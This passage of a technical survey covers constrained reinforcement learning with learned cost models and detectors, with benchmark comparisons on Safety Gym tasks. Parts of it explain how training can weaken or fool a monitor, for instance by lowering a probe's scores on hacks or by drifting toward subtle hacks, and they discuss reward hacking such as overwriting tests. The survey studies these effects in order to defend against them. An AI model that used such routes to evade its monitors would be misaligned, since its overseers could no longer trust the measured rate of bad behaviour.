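The term e(π₀) is the fit error, the cost model's average error on the kind of data it learned from. Developers can estimate it before RL starts by labelling some new outputs of π₀ and comparing the labels with the model's scores. The last bracket is the drift error, which appears when training moves the policy to outputs unlike the labelled ones. Developers cannot measure it before RL starts, because it depends on the policy that training will produce.

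Apart from sampling error, the true cost is the estimated cost plus e(π), the error under the current policy. Developers who measure e(π₀) before training and rely on it afterwards assume that training leaves the error unchanged.

Fit error can be large even when a cost model ranks every output correctly. Many cost models learn from comparisons in which annotators pick the worse of two outputs. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that they pick A as worse than B to σ(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that this method is designed to learn rankings, whereas a limit depends on the average cost.

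Suppose nine episodes have a cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 60. The average is 6.9, which breaks a limit of 5. A cost model that scores the tenth episode at 10 ranks all ten correctly, but its average is 1.9, so the limit appears to be met. Li and colleagues argue that such extreme costs are common in control tasks, because one failure leads to others, and that Bradley–Terry models tend to learn roughly symmetric cost distributions.

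The cost model can also overestimate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that when annotators compare two harmless answers, the cost model still has to score one as worse. This can make a policy too cautious, but it does not hide harm as an underestimate does.

### A detector that gets worse

Suppose the cost model is a detector that either flags an output or does not. It flags a share s of the bad outputs and, by mistake, a share u of the good ones. If the true rate of bad outputs is p, the share of all outputs it flags is

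f = sp + u(1 − p), which gives p = (f − u) / (s − u)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies its use with language models that grade other models' answers.

If a detector catches 95% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones, a 6% limit on flagged outputs keeps the true rate of bad outputs to at most 0.01/0.90, or about 1.1%. If the detector's catch rate falls to 30% during training, the bound rises to 0.01/0.25, or 4%. If it falls to 6%, the bound is 0.01/0.01, or 100%, so a policy that produces only bad outputs meets the limit. The flagged rate can be 6% in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the drop.

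A drop in false flags can weaken the guarantee in a similar way. If the policy learns a style that never triggers them, u falls to zero and the bound rises to 6.3%, even though the detector still catches 95% of bad outputs. The limit included room for false flags, and without them more bad outputs can fit under it.

Developers also have to estimate s and u. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a labelled calibration set and puts the estimates into the same formula. With 1,000 good outputs, an estimated false-flag rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the true false-flag rate is two standard errors lower, at 3.6%, the bound is 2.6% instead of 1.1%. Measuring s is harder when bad outputs are rare. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, developers would need to label about 110,000 answers to find 100 hacks.

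Error rates can also differ sharply between models. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The gap s − u was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, though the uncertainty range for the second figure included zero. The difference between the two models was smaller on mathematics questions. Nobody had trained either model against the judge, so drift error can occur even when a policy has not learned to fool its detector.

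*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model judge monitoring transaction agents in production caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that without independent human labels, a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate, because the judge may miss exactly the failures that are occurring.

### Why a penalty has the same weakness

A reward penalty on flagged outputs depends on the same gap, s − u. If each flag costs λ, a bad output loses sλ on average and a good one loses uλ, so the penalty makes bad outputs worse by only λ(s − u). In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a hack earns 3.0 more than a program that merely compiles. To cancel this advantage, λ has to be at least 3.0/(s − u):

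| Share of bad outputs the detector catches | Highest true rate under a 6% limit on flags | Penalty per flag that cancels the reward for a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 4% | 12 |
| 6% | 100% | 300 |

A fixed penalty of 5 would work until detection fell below 65%. Hacking would then increase expected reward even after the penalty, and on exercises too hard to solve honestly the best policy would always hack. The limit fails more gradually. At 30% detection, a policy that always hacked would have 30% of its outputs flagged, five times the limit, so the limit would still hold hacking to 4%. But no limit or fixed penalty works once the gap s − u is small enough. Two-sided projection has the same problem, because it holds the flagged rate constant while the true rate rises.

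This supports an objection in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) that constrained RL only moves the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying constraints. A one-sided limit still has one advantage over a penalty, but only while the flagged rate is below 6%. In that range the limit doesn't reward fooling the detector, whereas a penalty always does, because any change that reduces flags raises the score.

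### The two parts of the gradient

Training can reduce an estimated cost in two ways, and only one of them changes the model's outputs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two in the gradient. Suppose the detector is a probe that reads the activations of the model in training. Its score for an output y then depends on the model's parameters θ, and the estimated cost is

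J_Ĉ(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) ĉ_θ(y)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J_Ĉ = Σ_y ĉ_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇ĉ_θ(y)

Since ∇π equals π∇log π, each sum is an average over the model's own outputs:

∇J_Ĉ = E( ĉ ∇log π ) + E( ∇ĉ )

The first part, the output term, is the ordinary policy gradient with the probe's score in place of the reward. Reducing the cost through this term makes high-scoring outputs less likely. The second part, the scoring term, changes the activations so that the probe gives a lower score to the same text.

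The true cost of a fixed text does not depend on θ. A program that overwrites its tests is a hack whatever the model's activations were when it wrote the program. The gradient of the expected true cost is therefore E( c ∇log π ), with no scoring term. Lowering the estimate through the scoring term increases e(π) without directly reducing the behaviour.

Suppose a model hacks in half of its answers, and the probe scores each hack 0.95 and each honest answer 0. The estimated cost is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Training can halve this cost by reducing the hacking rate to 25% or by reducing the score of each hack to 0.475. Hacks earn reward, so only the first change lowers the reward, and reward training does not counteract the second.

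Projection does not avoid this problem. Suppose one parameter raises the share of hacks and another raises the probe's score for each hack. Both affect the estimated cost equally, so its gradient is (1, 1). For a reward step of (1, 0), one-sided projection without slack gives (0.5, −0.5). The estimated cost stays the same to first order, but the model hacks more. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 produces the same step. If the developers drop the scoring term, the gradient is (1, 0) and the projected step is (0, 0), which prevents the increase in hacking.

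Developers can drop this term by treating the score as a fixed number when they calculate the gradient, as they do with an ordinary reward. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed much more accurate in their RL experiments when they did this. The probe's behaviour can still change, though, because other updates alter the activations as a side effect. Developers can instead run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the outputs, so that a given text always gets the same score. A separate language-model judge has the same property.

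Even then, the output term can reduce detection by changing the mix of bad outputs. Suppose a detector catches 99% of crude hacks and 10% of subtle ones. If 95.5% of hacks are crude, it catches 95% overall. Because the detector flags crude hacks more often, training discourages them more strongly. Once only 22% of the remaining hacks are crude, overall detection is down to 30%, although the detector has not changed. A model can also learn to produce harmless but useless text that scores well. In long runs with a frozen reader, Fel and colleagues saw answers turn into repeated refusals and long moralising passages.

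### Bounding drift by distance from the starting policy

Drift error should be small if the policy stays close to the one that produced the labelled data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards, and reversing the signs gives the result for costs. Let r be the correlation between true and estimated cost under π₀, and σ_C and σ_Ĉ their standard deviations. Then

( J_C(π) − J_C(π₀) ) / σ_C ≤ (1/r) × [ ( J_Ĉ(π) − J_Ĉ(π₀) ) / σ_Ĉ + √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

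The distance χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's outputs. If training makes half the outputs 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, χ² is 0.01. If it removes half the outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, χ² is 1. For policies that act over many steps, the formula compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

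The bound is weak for rare behaviours. With a true rate of 1% and the original detector (95% detection and 5% false flags), the correlation r is only 0.38, because most flags are false. If training leaves the flagged rate unchanged, the bound allows the true rate to rise by 2.4 percentage points at a distance of 0.01 and by 24 points at a distance of 1.

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence from the starting model, which rises much less than χ² when a very rare output becomes more frequent. If a hack goes from one answer in a million to one in a hundred, and the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while χ² is about 100. Rare outputs are also the most likely to be missing from the labelled data.

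Staying close to the starting policy can help more in practice than this bound suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to increase average traffic speed, as a proxy for reducing commute times. The cars learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but made the loss under the true reward about 25 times larger than with the starting policy. With a χ² penalty, training instead cut that loss to about half its starting level. They chose the best penalty weight by checking the true reward. Developers with only a learned cost would have to approximate that check by labelling outputs.

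### Safety margins and pessimistic estimates

The simplest remedy is a stricter limit on the estimate. To keep the true rate at or below p_max even if detection falls to s_min, developers can set the flagged limit to

f_max = u + p_max (s_min − u)

For a true rate of 1% and detection as low as 30%, this gives a limit of 5.25%. If detection falls further, to 6%, the true rate could still reach 25%. This limit is also hard to enforce. In a batch of 256 answers, the flagged rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so training cannot reliably distinguish 5.25% from 6%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 47,500 answers. A policy can get its flagged rate below the 5% false-flag rate only by changing the detector's error rates, so a limit of 4% would directly push training towards changing them.

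Li and colleagues build a margin into the cost model itself. A score of zero marks the limit. Ordinary training pushes the score of each unsafe example above zero, while their method pushes it above a positive number δ, leaving what they call a dead zone between zero and δ. They prove that this gives unsafe examples higher scores at every stage of training, which counteracts the underestimate. They do not prove that the average reaches its true value, so developers still have to choose δ by experiment.

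Another approach is to train several cost models and combine their estimates pessimistically. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two ways to do this for rewards, using either the lowest estimate or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For costs, the equivalents are the highest estimate and the mean plus a multiple of the variance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the maximum of four estimates of future cost, and describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely.

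How much combining detectors helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If four detectors each miss 70% of a new kind of hack independently, at least one flags 76% of them, but if all four miss the same hacks, the group catches only 30%. Shared misses are a real risk when the detectors learn from the same labels. Independent mistakes also raise the false-flag rate, since four independent 5% rates combine to 18.5%.

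A pessimistic cost estimate can guarantee that a limit holds when developers can bound the uncertainty mathematically. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) studies an agent that has a safe policy to fall back on while the environment's dynamics are unknown. The agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of following the safe policy from then on. If the total could exceed the limit, the agent switches to the safe policy. The paper proves that this keeps every training episode safe. The proof covers uncertainty about the environment but assumes that the agent observes the true cost, so it does not cover a detector that classifies bad outputs as good.

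### High-confidence tests on held-out data

Instead of adding margins during training, developers can require statistical evidence before they accept a policy. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, formalise this as a requirement on the training algorithm a:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, g measures how far the resulting policy exceeds the limit, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

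Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which a policy chooses insulin doses before meals. A new policy was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than the original policy did. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often broke this constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data.

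The experiment is stronger evidence for held-out testing than for using constraints instead of penalties. The standard algorithm returned the policy it predicted to be best without testing its safety, and developers could add such a test to training with a penalty. The simulator also measured blood sugar directly, so the test had to account only for sampling error. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained.

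Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the method to language models with a learned cost model. During training, they limit the average estimated cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the final test. They then sample answers to m held-out prompts and accept the model only if

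mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m ≤ 0

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. For example, suppose the mean cost is −0.05, the standard deviation is 2 and the required confidence is 90%, which makes t about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts the bound is −0.01 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts it is 0.03 and the model fails, although its average is the same.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, but they define "unsafe" by the average output of the cost model. The guarantee would hold even for a useless cost model that gave every answer a cost of −1, because every policy would then pass. It therefore covers sampling error but not fit or drift error. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, a limitation they acknowledge.

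In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model by this definition. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just below the allowed 10%. In a separate comparison with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin or the test, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers for harmlessness on 46% of 100 prompts and the earlier method's on 29%. This is some evidence about harm itself, since GPT-4 did not supply the training cost, but a comparison between two models does not show that either meets a limit.

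### Labelling new outputs and refitting the estimator

To measure drift error, developers have to label outputs of the current policy, but they may not need many. If they label 300 random outputs and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This holds however the detector's accuracy has changed, provided that the labels are correct and users' prompts resemble those in the sample.

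Labels and detector scores can also work together. Fiedler examines PPI++, an estimator that starts from the average of the labels and adjusts it by the difference in average detector score between a large unlabelled sample and the labelled one:

estimate = label average + w × (large-sample score average − labelled-sample score average)

The weight w shrinks when the detector predicts the labels poorly, so a bad detector adds little error. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from PPI++ contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even with weak judges. The Rogan–Gladen formula did much worse when it used error rates measured on one model to correct scores for another. PPI++ needs labelled outputs from the model being evaluated, so it needs new labels as training proceeds.

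New labels can also improve the detector. Li and colleagues train their cost model on existing comparisons, then update it with new ones during RL. How often the model needs updating depends on how fast the policy changes. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to ignore backgrounds by penalising its use of one direction in its activations. When they kept this direction fixed, the classifier began to represent the background along other directions. When they recalculated it every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%.

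A refit corrects the detector for the current policy, but the next update can start to move the policy away from the outputs used in the refit. Developers therefore still need to check the true rate of bad outputs using labels not used in the refit, since a detector looks more accurate on examples it has learned from. With 20 checks in a run, each would need about 600 labelled outputs, none of them bad, to keep the chance that any of them accepts a policy with a bad-output rate of at least 1% below 5%. That is 12,000 labels in total, and checks that tolerate a few bad outputs, like the earlier test that allowed five hacks in 2,000 answers, would need more.

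## Benchmark experiments in simulated control tasks

Few of the assumptions behind the theorems hold for a neural network that learns from noisy samples, so researchers also compare methods by experiment, mostly with simulated robots and vehicles. The simulator records exactly when a robot hits an obstacle or moves too fast, so a violation comes from the training method rather than a mistaken cost model.

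### Tasks, costs and limits

Much of this work goes back to Safety Gym, a set of tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. A robot moves around an open arena with a goal and randomly placed hazards. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards, while the most complex, Doggo, has four legs and 12 joints. The robot earns a small reward for moving towards the goal and a large one for reaching it, and then a new goal appears. Hazards often lie between the robot and the goal. Touching one has a cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, so the fastest route is often unsafe.

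*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) presents the successor to Safety Gym that most current papers use. In its navigation tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles, and higher levels add hazards. In its velocity tasks, simulated animals and walking machines earn reward for moving forwards, and each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. The usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode. An episode normally has 1,000 steps, so a robot in a velocity task may exceed the threshold in 2.5% of them.

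Most papers report the final cost, averaged over the last part of training, which can hide how often the cost exceeded the limit along the way. *CSPO* reports costs over the last 100 of 500 epochs (20,000 steps of experience each) and also counts the epochs above the limit, starting 30% of the way through training. On the PointGoal task, ordinary primal-dual training had a lower final cost than CSPO (22.0 versus 23.7), but it exceeded the limit of 25 in about 112 epochs, compared with 66 for CSPO.

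Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, instead add up the amounts by which each policy exceeds the limit during training, a total called strong violation in the theorems. Wagner and colleagues evaluate only the trained policy, because they assume that training happens in a simulator where violations do no harm. These choices affect which method looks best.

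### Why the multiplier overshoots

The swings in the shortcut example arose because the Lagrange multiplier λ adds up past violations. The same can happen in a robot task. Suppose the limit is 25 and the multiplier changes by 0.02 for each unit of cost above or below it:

λ_new = max( 0, λ + 0.02 (J_C − 25) )

Suppose also that each policy update then changes the cost by 10(1 − λ). The cost rises while λ is below 1, because the reward outweighs the penalty, and falls while λ is above 1. Training starts at the limit with λ at zero:

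| Update | Measured cost | λ after the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 43 | 1.81 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 15 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.01 |

The multiplier reacts late. It reaches 1 only at update 3, when the cost is already almost twice the limit. It also stays high too long. When the cost returns to 25 at update 7, λ is at its peak, because it is the sum of every excess so far with almost nothing subtracted. The cost therefore falls to about 3, where the robot gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. By update 14 the cycle is starting again.

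Control engineers call this kind of multiplier update integral control, because the correction depends on the accumulated error. The multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag when they trained the simulated robot Doggo to press buttons, and they found oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. They point out that convergence proofs for primal-dual methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the problem worse.

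A faster multiplier helps up to a point. In the example, raising its learning rate from 0.02 to 0.08 halves the length of the cycle and cuts the highest excess from 22 to 12. In the earlier shortcut example, one learning rate controlled both the policy and the multiplier, so changing it affected only the speed of the cycle. On DoggoGoal2, a harder task with a limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues also found that faster multipliers made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the reward fell too. Costs measured from a few episodes are noisy, and a fast multiplier turns this noise into large swings between pursuing reward and avoiding cost, so the robot learns less of its task.

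### The control-theory remedy

Engineers usually deal with a slow integral controller by adding two terms, which gives a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Stooke and colleagues applied this to the multiplier:

λ = max( 0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_prev) )

Here I is the running sum of J_C − d, with the sum kept at or above zero, J_prev is the value of J_C at the previous update, and the three K's are weights called gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives ordinary primal-dual training.

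The proportional term K_P responds to the current violation and is zero when there is none. Adding K_P = 0.04 to the example, with K_I still at 0.02, reduces the peak cost from 47 to 39. The cost then dips only to about 23 before settling at 25. The total excess up to update 14 falls from about 100 to 58, and there is no second cycle of the same size.

The derivative term K_D responds to rising costs, even below the limit. With K_D at 0.1 and a running sum of zero, a jump in cost from 5 to 15 makes the proportional term −0.4 and the derivative term 1, so λ is 0.6 while the cost is still 10 below the limit. This slows the policy's approach to the limit. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't discourage improvement.

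Stooke and colleagues compared their method with ordinary primal-dual training on four tasks, using a wide range of values for the integral gain K_I and four runs per setting. Adding the proportional term reduced total violation on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and adding the proportional term made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, the new method achieved both high reward and low total violation, which ordinary primal-dual training did not do at any value of K_I. In a separate test on DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, adding the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

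This is good evidence for the remedy, because the old method was tested over the same range of K_I values. The researchers set the new gains by hand, but the improvement held for more than one value of K_P. The experiments cover only primal-dual training, so they don't show that a PID multiplier is better than a projection method.

Suitable PID gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If developers multiply all rewards by 10, the correct λ also grows tenfold, so unchanged gains are effectively ten times weaker. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, the learning curves were then nearly identical for reward scales that differed by a factor of 100.

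A more recent method estimates all the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with this method and shows that the ordinary and PID updates can be written as special cases of it.

### How much the multiplier settings matter

The multiplier's starting value matters, as does how fast it changes. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a high starting value makes early exploration safer but can prevent the robot from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. *CSPO* tested four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier. With PPO-Lagrangian, the standard primal-dual baseline, high starting values often led to overcautious policies, and low ones often led to long violations or oscillating costs. CSPO was less sensitive to both settings,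 although a starting value of 0.1 still reduced its reward and left part of its cost allowance unused.

*Safety-Gymnasium* also warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation, which seems to contradict Stooke and colleagues. Both can be right, because a multiplier that updates quickly can remove slow swings in the cost and still fluctuate in response to noise.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) likewise found primal-dual methods sensitive to this learning rate, most of all a method that uses a network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. The paper's proposed method, USL, gave almost identical learning curves for every sufficiently large value of its penalty factor κ, as the theory of exact penalties would suggest.

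Fixed weights have no lag, but the right value varies by task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 on agents it had already trained. The largest weight at which agents kept more than 75% of the reward they earned without a penalty was 30 for PointGoal and Ant, 10 for CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and only 1 for DarkRoom, where a weight of 3 reduced reward by at least a quarter.

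Learning the multiplier avoids the search for a fixed penalty weight, but the controller violates the limit while the multiplier is being learned. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations of temperature limits, and a learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared. Early in training, however, when the multiplier was still small, the controller followed power demand and violated the limits.

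### Comparisons with a limit of 25

Ray, Achiam and Amodei included CPO, the one-sided trust-region method, in their 2019 comparison. Stooke and colleagues report that simple primal-dual methods did as well as CPO or better, although CPO might be expected to keep to the limit more closely because it has no multiplier that lags behind.

*CSPO* provides a more recent comparison on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds (independent runs with different random starting points) per method. The table shows five of the tasks. Each cell gives the final reward and then the final cost, both averaged over the middle half of the results to reduce the effect of outliers:

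| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | CarButton | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO (primal-dual with a correction above the limit) | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 0.70 / 23.4 | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (primal-dual) | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 |
| PID multiplier | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
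| CPO (one-sided trust region) | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| IPO (logarithmic barrier) | 23.4 / 27.5 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 1.13 / 34.7 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 186 / 27.1 |

On the navigation tasks, CPO again kept to the limit less well than PPO-Lagrangian. CPO ended above the limit of 25 on three of the four tasks, by as much as 8.3, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two, by at most 1.8. On the Ant and Humanoid velocity tasks, however, CPO finished well below the limit and PPO-Lagrangian ended close to it. CPO's near-guarantee for each update therefore did not make it consistently better at keeping to the limit.

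IPO was worse at staying within the limit, exceeding it on eight of the nine tasks. A barrier needs a safe starting point and accurate cost estimates, neither of which is available with an untrained robot.

CSPO's final cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. It also recovered from violations faster, in an average of 2.3 to 8.2 epochs depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 26.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. However, it did not always have fewer violations. On PointButton, CSPO was above the limit in 104 epochs, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on Ant the two were almost equal. This is unsurprising, since CSPO's correction acts only after a violation has occurred.

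The paper's claim that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns on the velocity tasks is too strong. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same update problem as CPO in a simpler way, had a return of 2,871 and a cost of 20.3, while CSPO had a return of 2,008 and a cost of 15.5. Some of the other differences are within the margin of error. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarGoal was 26.8 ± 2.0, so its true cost may have been within the limit.

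The PID multiplier's low rewards on navigation tasks are harder to explain, since it did well in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Unsuitable PID gains are a plausible cause, because the right gains depend on the scale of the reward.

### Comparisons with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues tested their method, SB-TRPO, against ten others on seven tasks with a limit of zero, again with five seeds. They measured how many episodes had no violation at all, and a "safe reward" that counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. The table gives the safe reward and then the share of violation-free episodes:

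| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Point Push | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 1.6 / 68% | 0.33 / 79% | 860 / 100% | 48 / 98% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 / 86% | 1.3 / 47% | −0.29 / 59% | 510 / 58% | 18 / 57% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.3 / 86% | −1.2 / 77% | 880 / 100% | −3.8 / 99% |
| P3O (rectified penalty) | 7.1 / 94% | −0.02 / 64% | 0.23 / 78% | 110 / 98% | 94 / 88% |

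CPO was often the safer method but did very little of the task. On Car Circle, which rewards fast circling near the edge of a safe area, the robot trained with CPO moved back and forth near the centre. The earlier two-decision example, in which CPO never leaves its recovery mode, predicts this kind of failure.

P3O is Zhang and colleagues' penalised method. With a limit of zero, its rectified penalty is the same as an ordinary reward penalty, so its results also show how a simple penalty performs. Those results were decent but uneven. P3O came close to SB-TRPO on Point Push and got almost twice the reward on Swimmer, though with more violations, but it did badly on Hopper.

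No method came near the limit on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, and about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Even CPO, which earned negative reward, had a cost of 9.3 there. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs, because a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets no warning, and they recommend additional safeguards when using such a policy.

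They also reran four of the baselines with a limit of 15. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, but its share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54%. On Swimmer, the violation-free share fell from 99% to 0.1%. The policy took a few unsafe steps in almost every episode, which a limit on the average allowed.

The relaxed limit made the results on Point Goal much closer. RCPO, the method of Tessler and colleagues, had a safe reward of 1.0 with 71% of episodes free of violations, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%. Part of SB-TRPO's advantage on this task therefore exists because the other methods handle a limit of exactly zero badly. Developers who want few violations may do reasonably well by giving an ordinary method a small positive limit, although this would have worked very badly on Swimmer.

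### Steering to the limit from both sides

BSPG, the boundary-seeking method, has much less experimental support. Fan and colleagues tested it on one task, SafetyPointGoal1, where it earned more reward than its two competitors, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost close to the limit, while theirs settled well below it. They show this in a single figure, without giving scores or the number of seeds, and say the result does not establish a general ranking.

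Results in *CSPO* cast doubt on the need for a two-sided pull towards the cost limit. On PointGoal, the lowest final cost among the methods with reported results was 22.0, so even methods without such a pull came close to the limit of 25. On Hopper and Swimmer, CSPO earned the highest reward of any method listed, at costs of only 7.1 and 4.8. Pushing those policies up to 25 would have added violations with no obvious benefit. The policies may not be optimal, so more reward could be available nearer the limit, but the other methods that got closer to it did not earn more.

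### Controlling the cost of exploration

So far, the policy that collects experience has also been the policy under test. Off-policy methods separate the two. They reuse stored experience many times, so they need less new data. They also often add exploration to the policy's actions, so the cost during training can be much higher than the cost of the policy itself.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, a method that limits both. Ordinary optimistic exploration shifts each action towards the highest reward that the robot could plausibly get, given its uncertainty. COX-Q makes the same shift when the predicted cost is within the limit. Above the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost. This is a one-sided projection applied to single actions,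 not to the network's parameters.

COX-Q then sets the size of the shift. If the predicted cost is r below the limit and rises by s per unit of movement, the shift is at most r/s. With r = 2 and s = 0.5, for example, the action can move by at most 4 units, even if the exploration rule would allow 6. If the predicted cost is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, the action doesn't move. COX-Q also lowers the maximum shift when recent training costs exceed the limit and raises it when they don't.

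This depends on accurate predictions of future cost. Off-policy training tends to underestimate costs because the policy favours actions with low predicted costs, even when those predictions are wrong. COX-Q therefore trains five networks to predict the whole distribution of future costs, and in the velocity tasks it discards some of the lowest predictions.

Li, Kooij and Spaan ran ten seeds on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, COX-Q's policies soon reached test costs near zero, and its training costs stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one task. The Humanoid task provided no information about safety because none of the other methods taught the robot to walk fast enough to break the speed limit.

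On the navigation tasks, COX-Q did about as well without its rule for limiting exploration. Reward and cost pulled exploration in opposite directions in fewer than 10% of early steps. Early in training, the networks underestimated the cost, so COX-Q exceeded the cost limit in both training and testing. The researchers conclude that with sparse costs, underestimation is a bigger problem than exploration. The simulator gives the exact cost of each step, but the training method still has to predict the total cost of future steps and can get this wrong.

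The last experiment used SMARTS, a traffic simulator, with one training run per method and 2,000 test drives. At an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q's car crashed 12 times. CAL, an earlier off-policy method with cautious cost estimates, crashed 23 times, and a PID-controlled on-policy method crashed 183 times. During training, however, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events and CAL had 739. CAL also had fewer unsafe events during training in the other two scenarios, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether training takes place on real roads.

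The limit in this experiment was 0.01 per drive, and each crash or other unsafe event counted as 10, so the limit allowed one unsafe event per thousand drives. COX-Q had 14 unsafe events in 2,000 drives at the intersection, seven times the number allowed. This was the best result in any of the three scenarios.

### How fairly the papers tuned their baselines

Each of these papers proposes a method and reports that it does well, so the treatment of the competing methods matters:

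| Study | Seeds per setting | Tuning of the new method | Tuning of the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 4 | Gains set by hand | Same range of multiplier rates as the new method |
| *CSPO* | 5 | One value of α for navigation, another for velocity tasks | One setting per method for all tasks |
| Wagner and colleagues | 5 | Grid search for β, then one value for all tasks | Library defaults, with the limit changed to zero |
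| Fan and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Not given |
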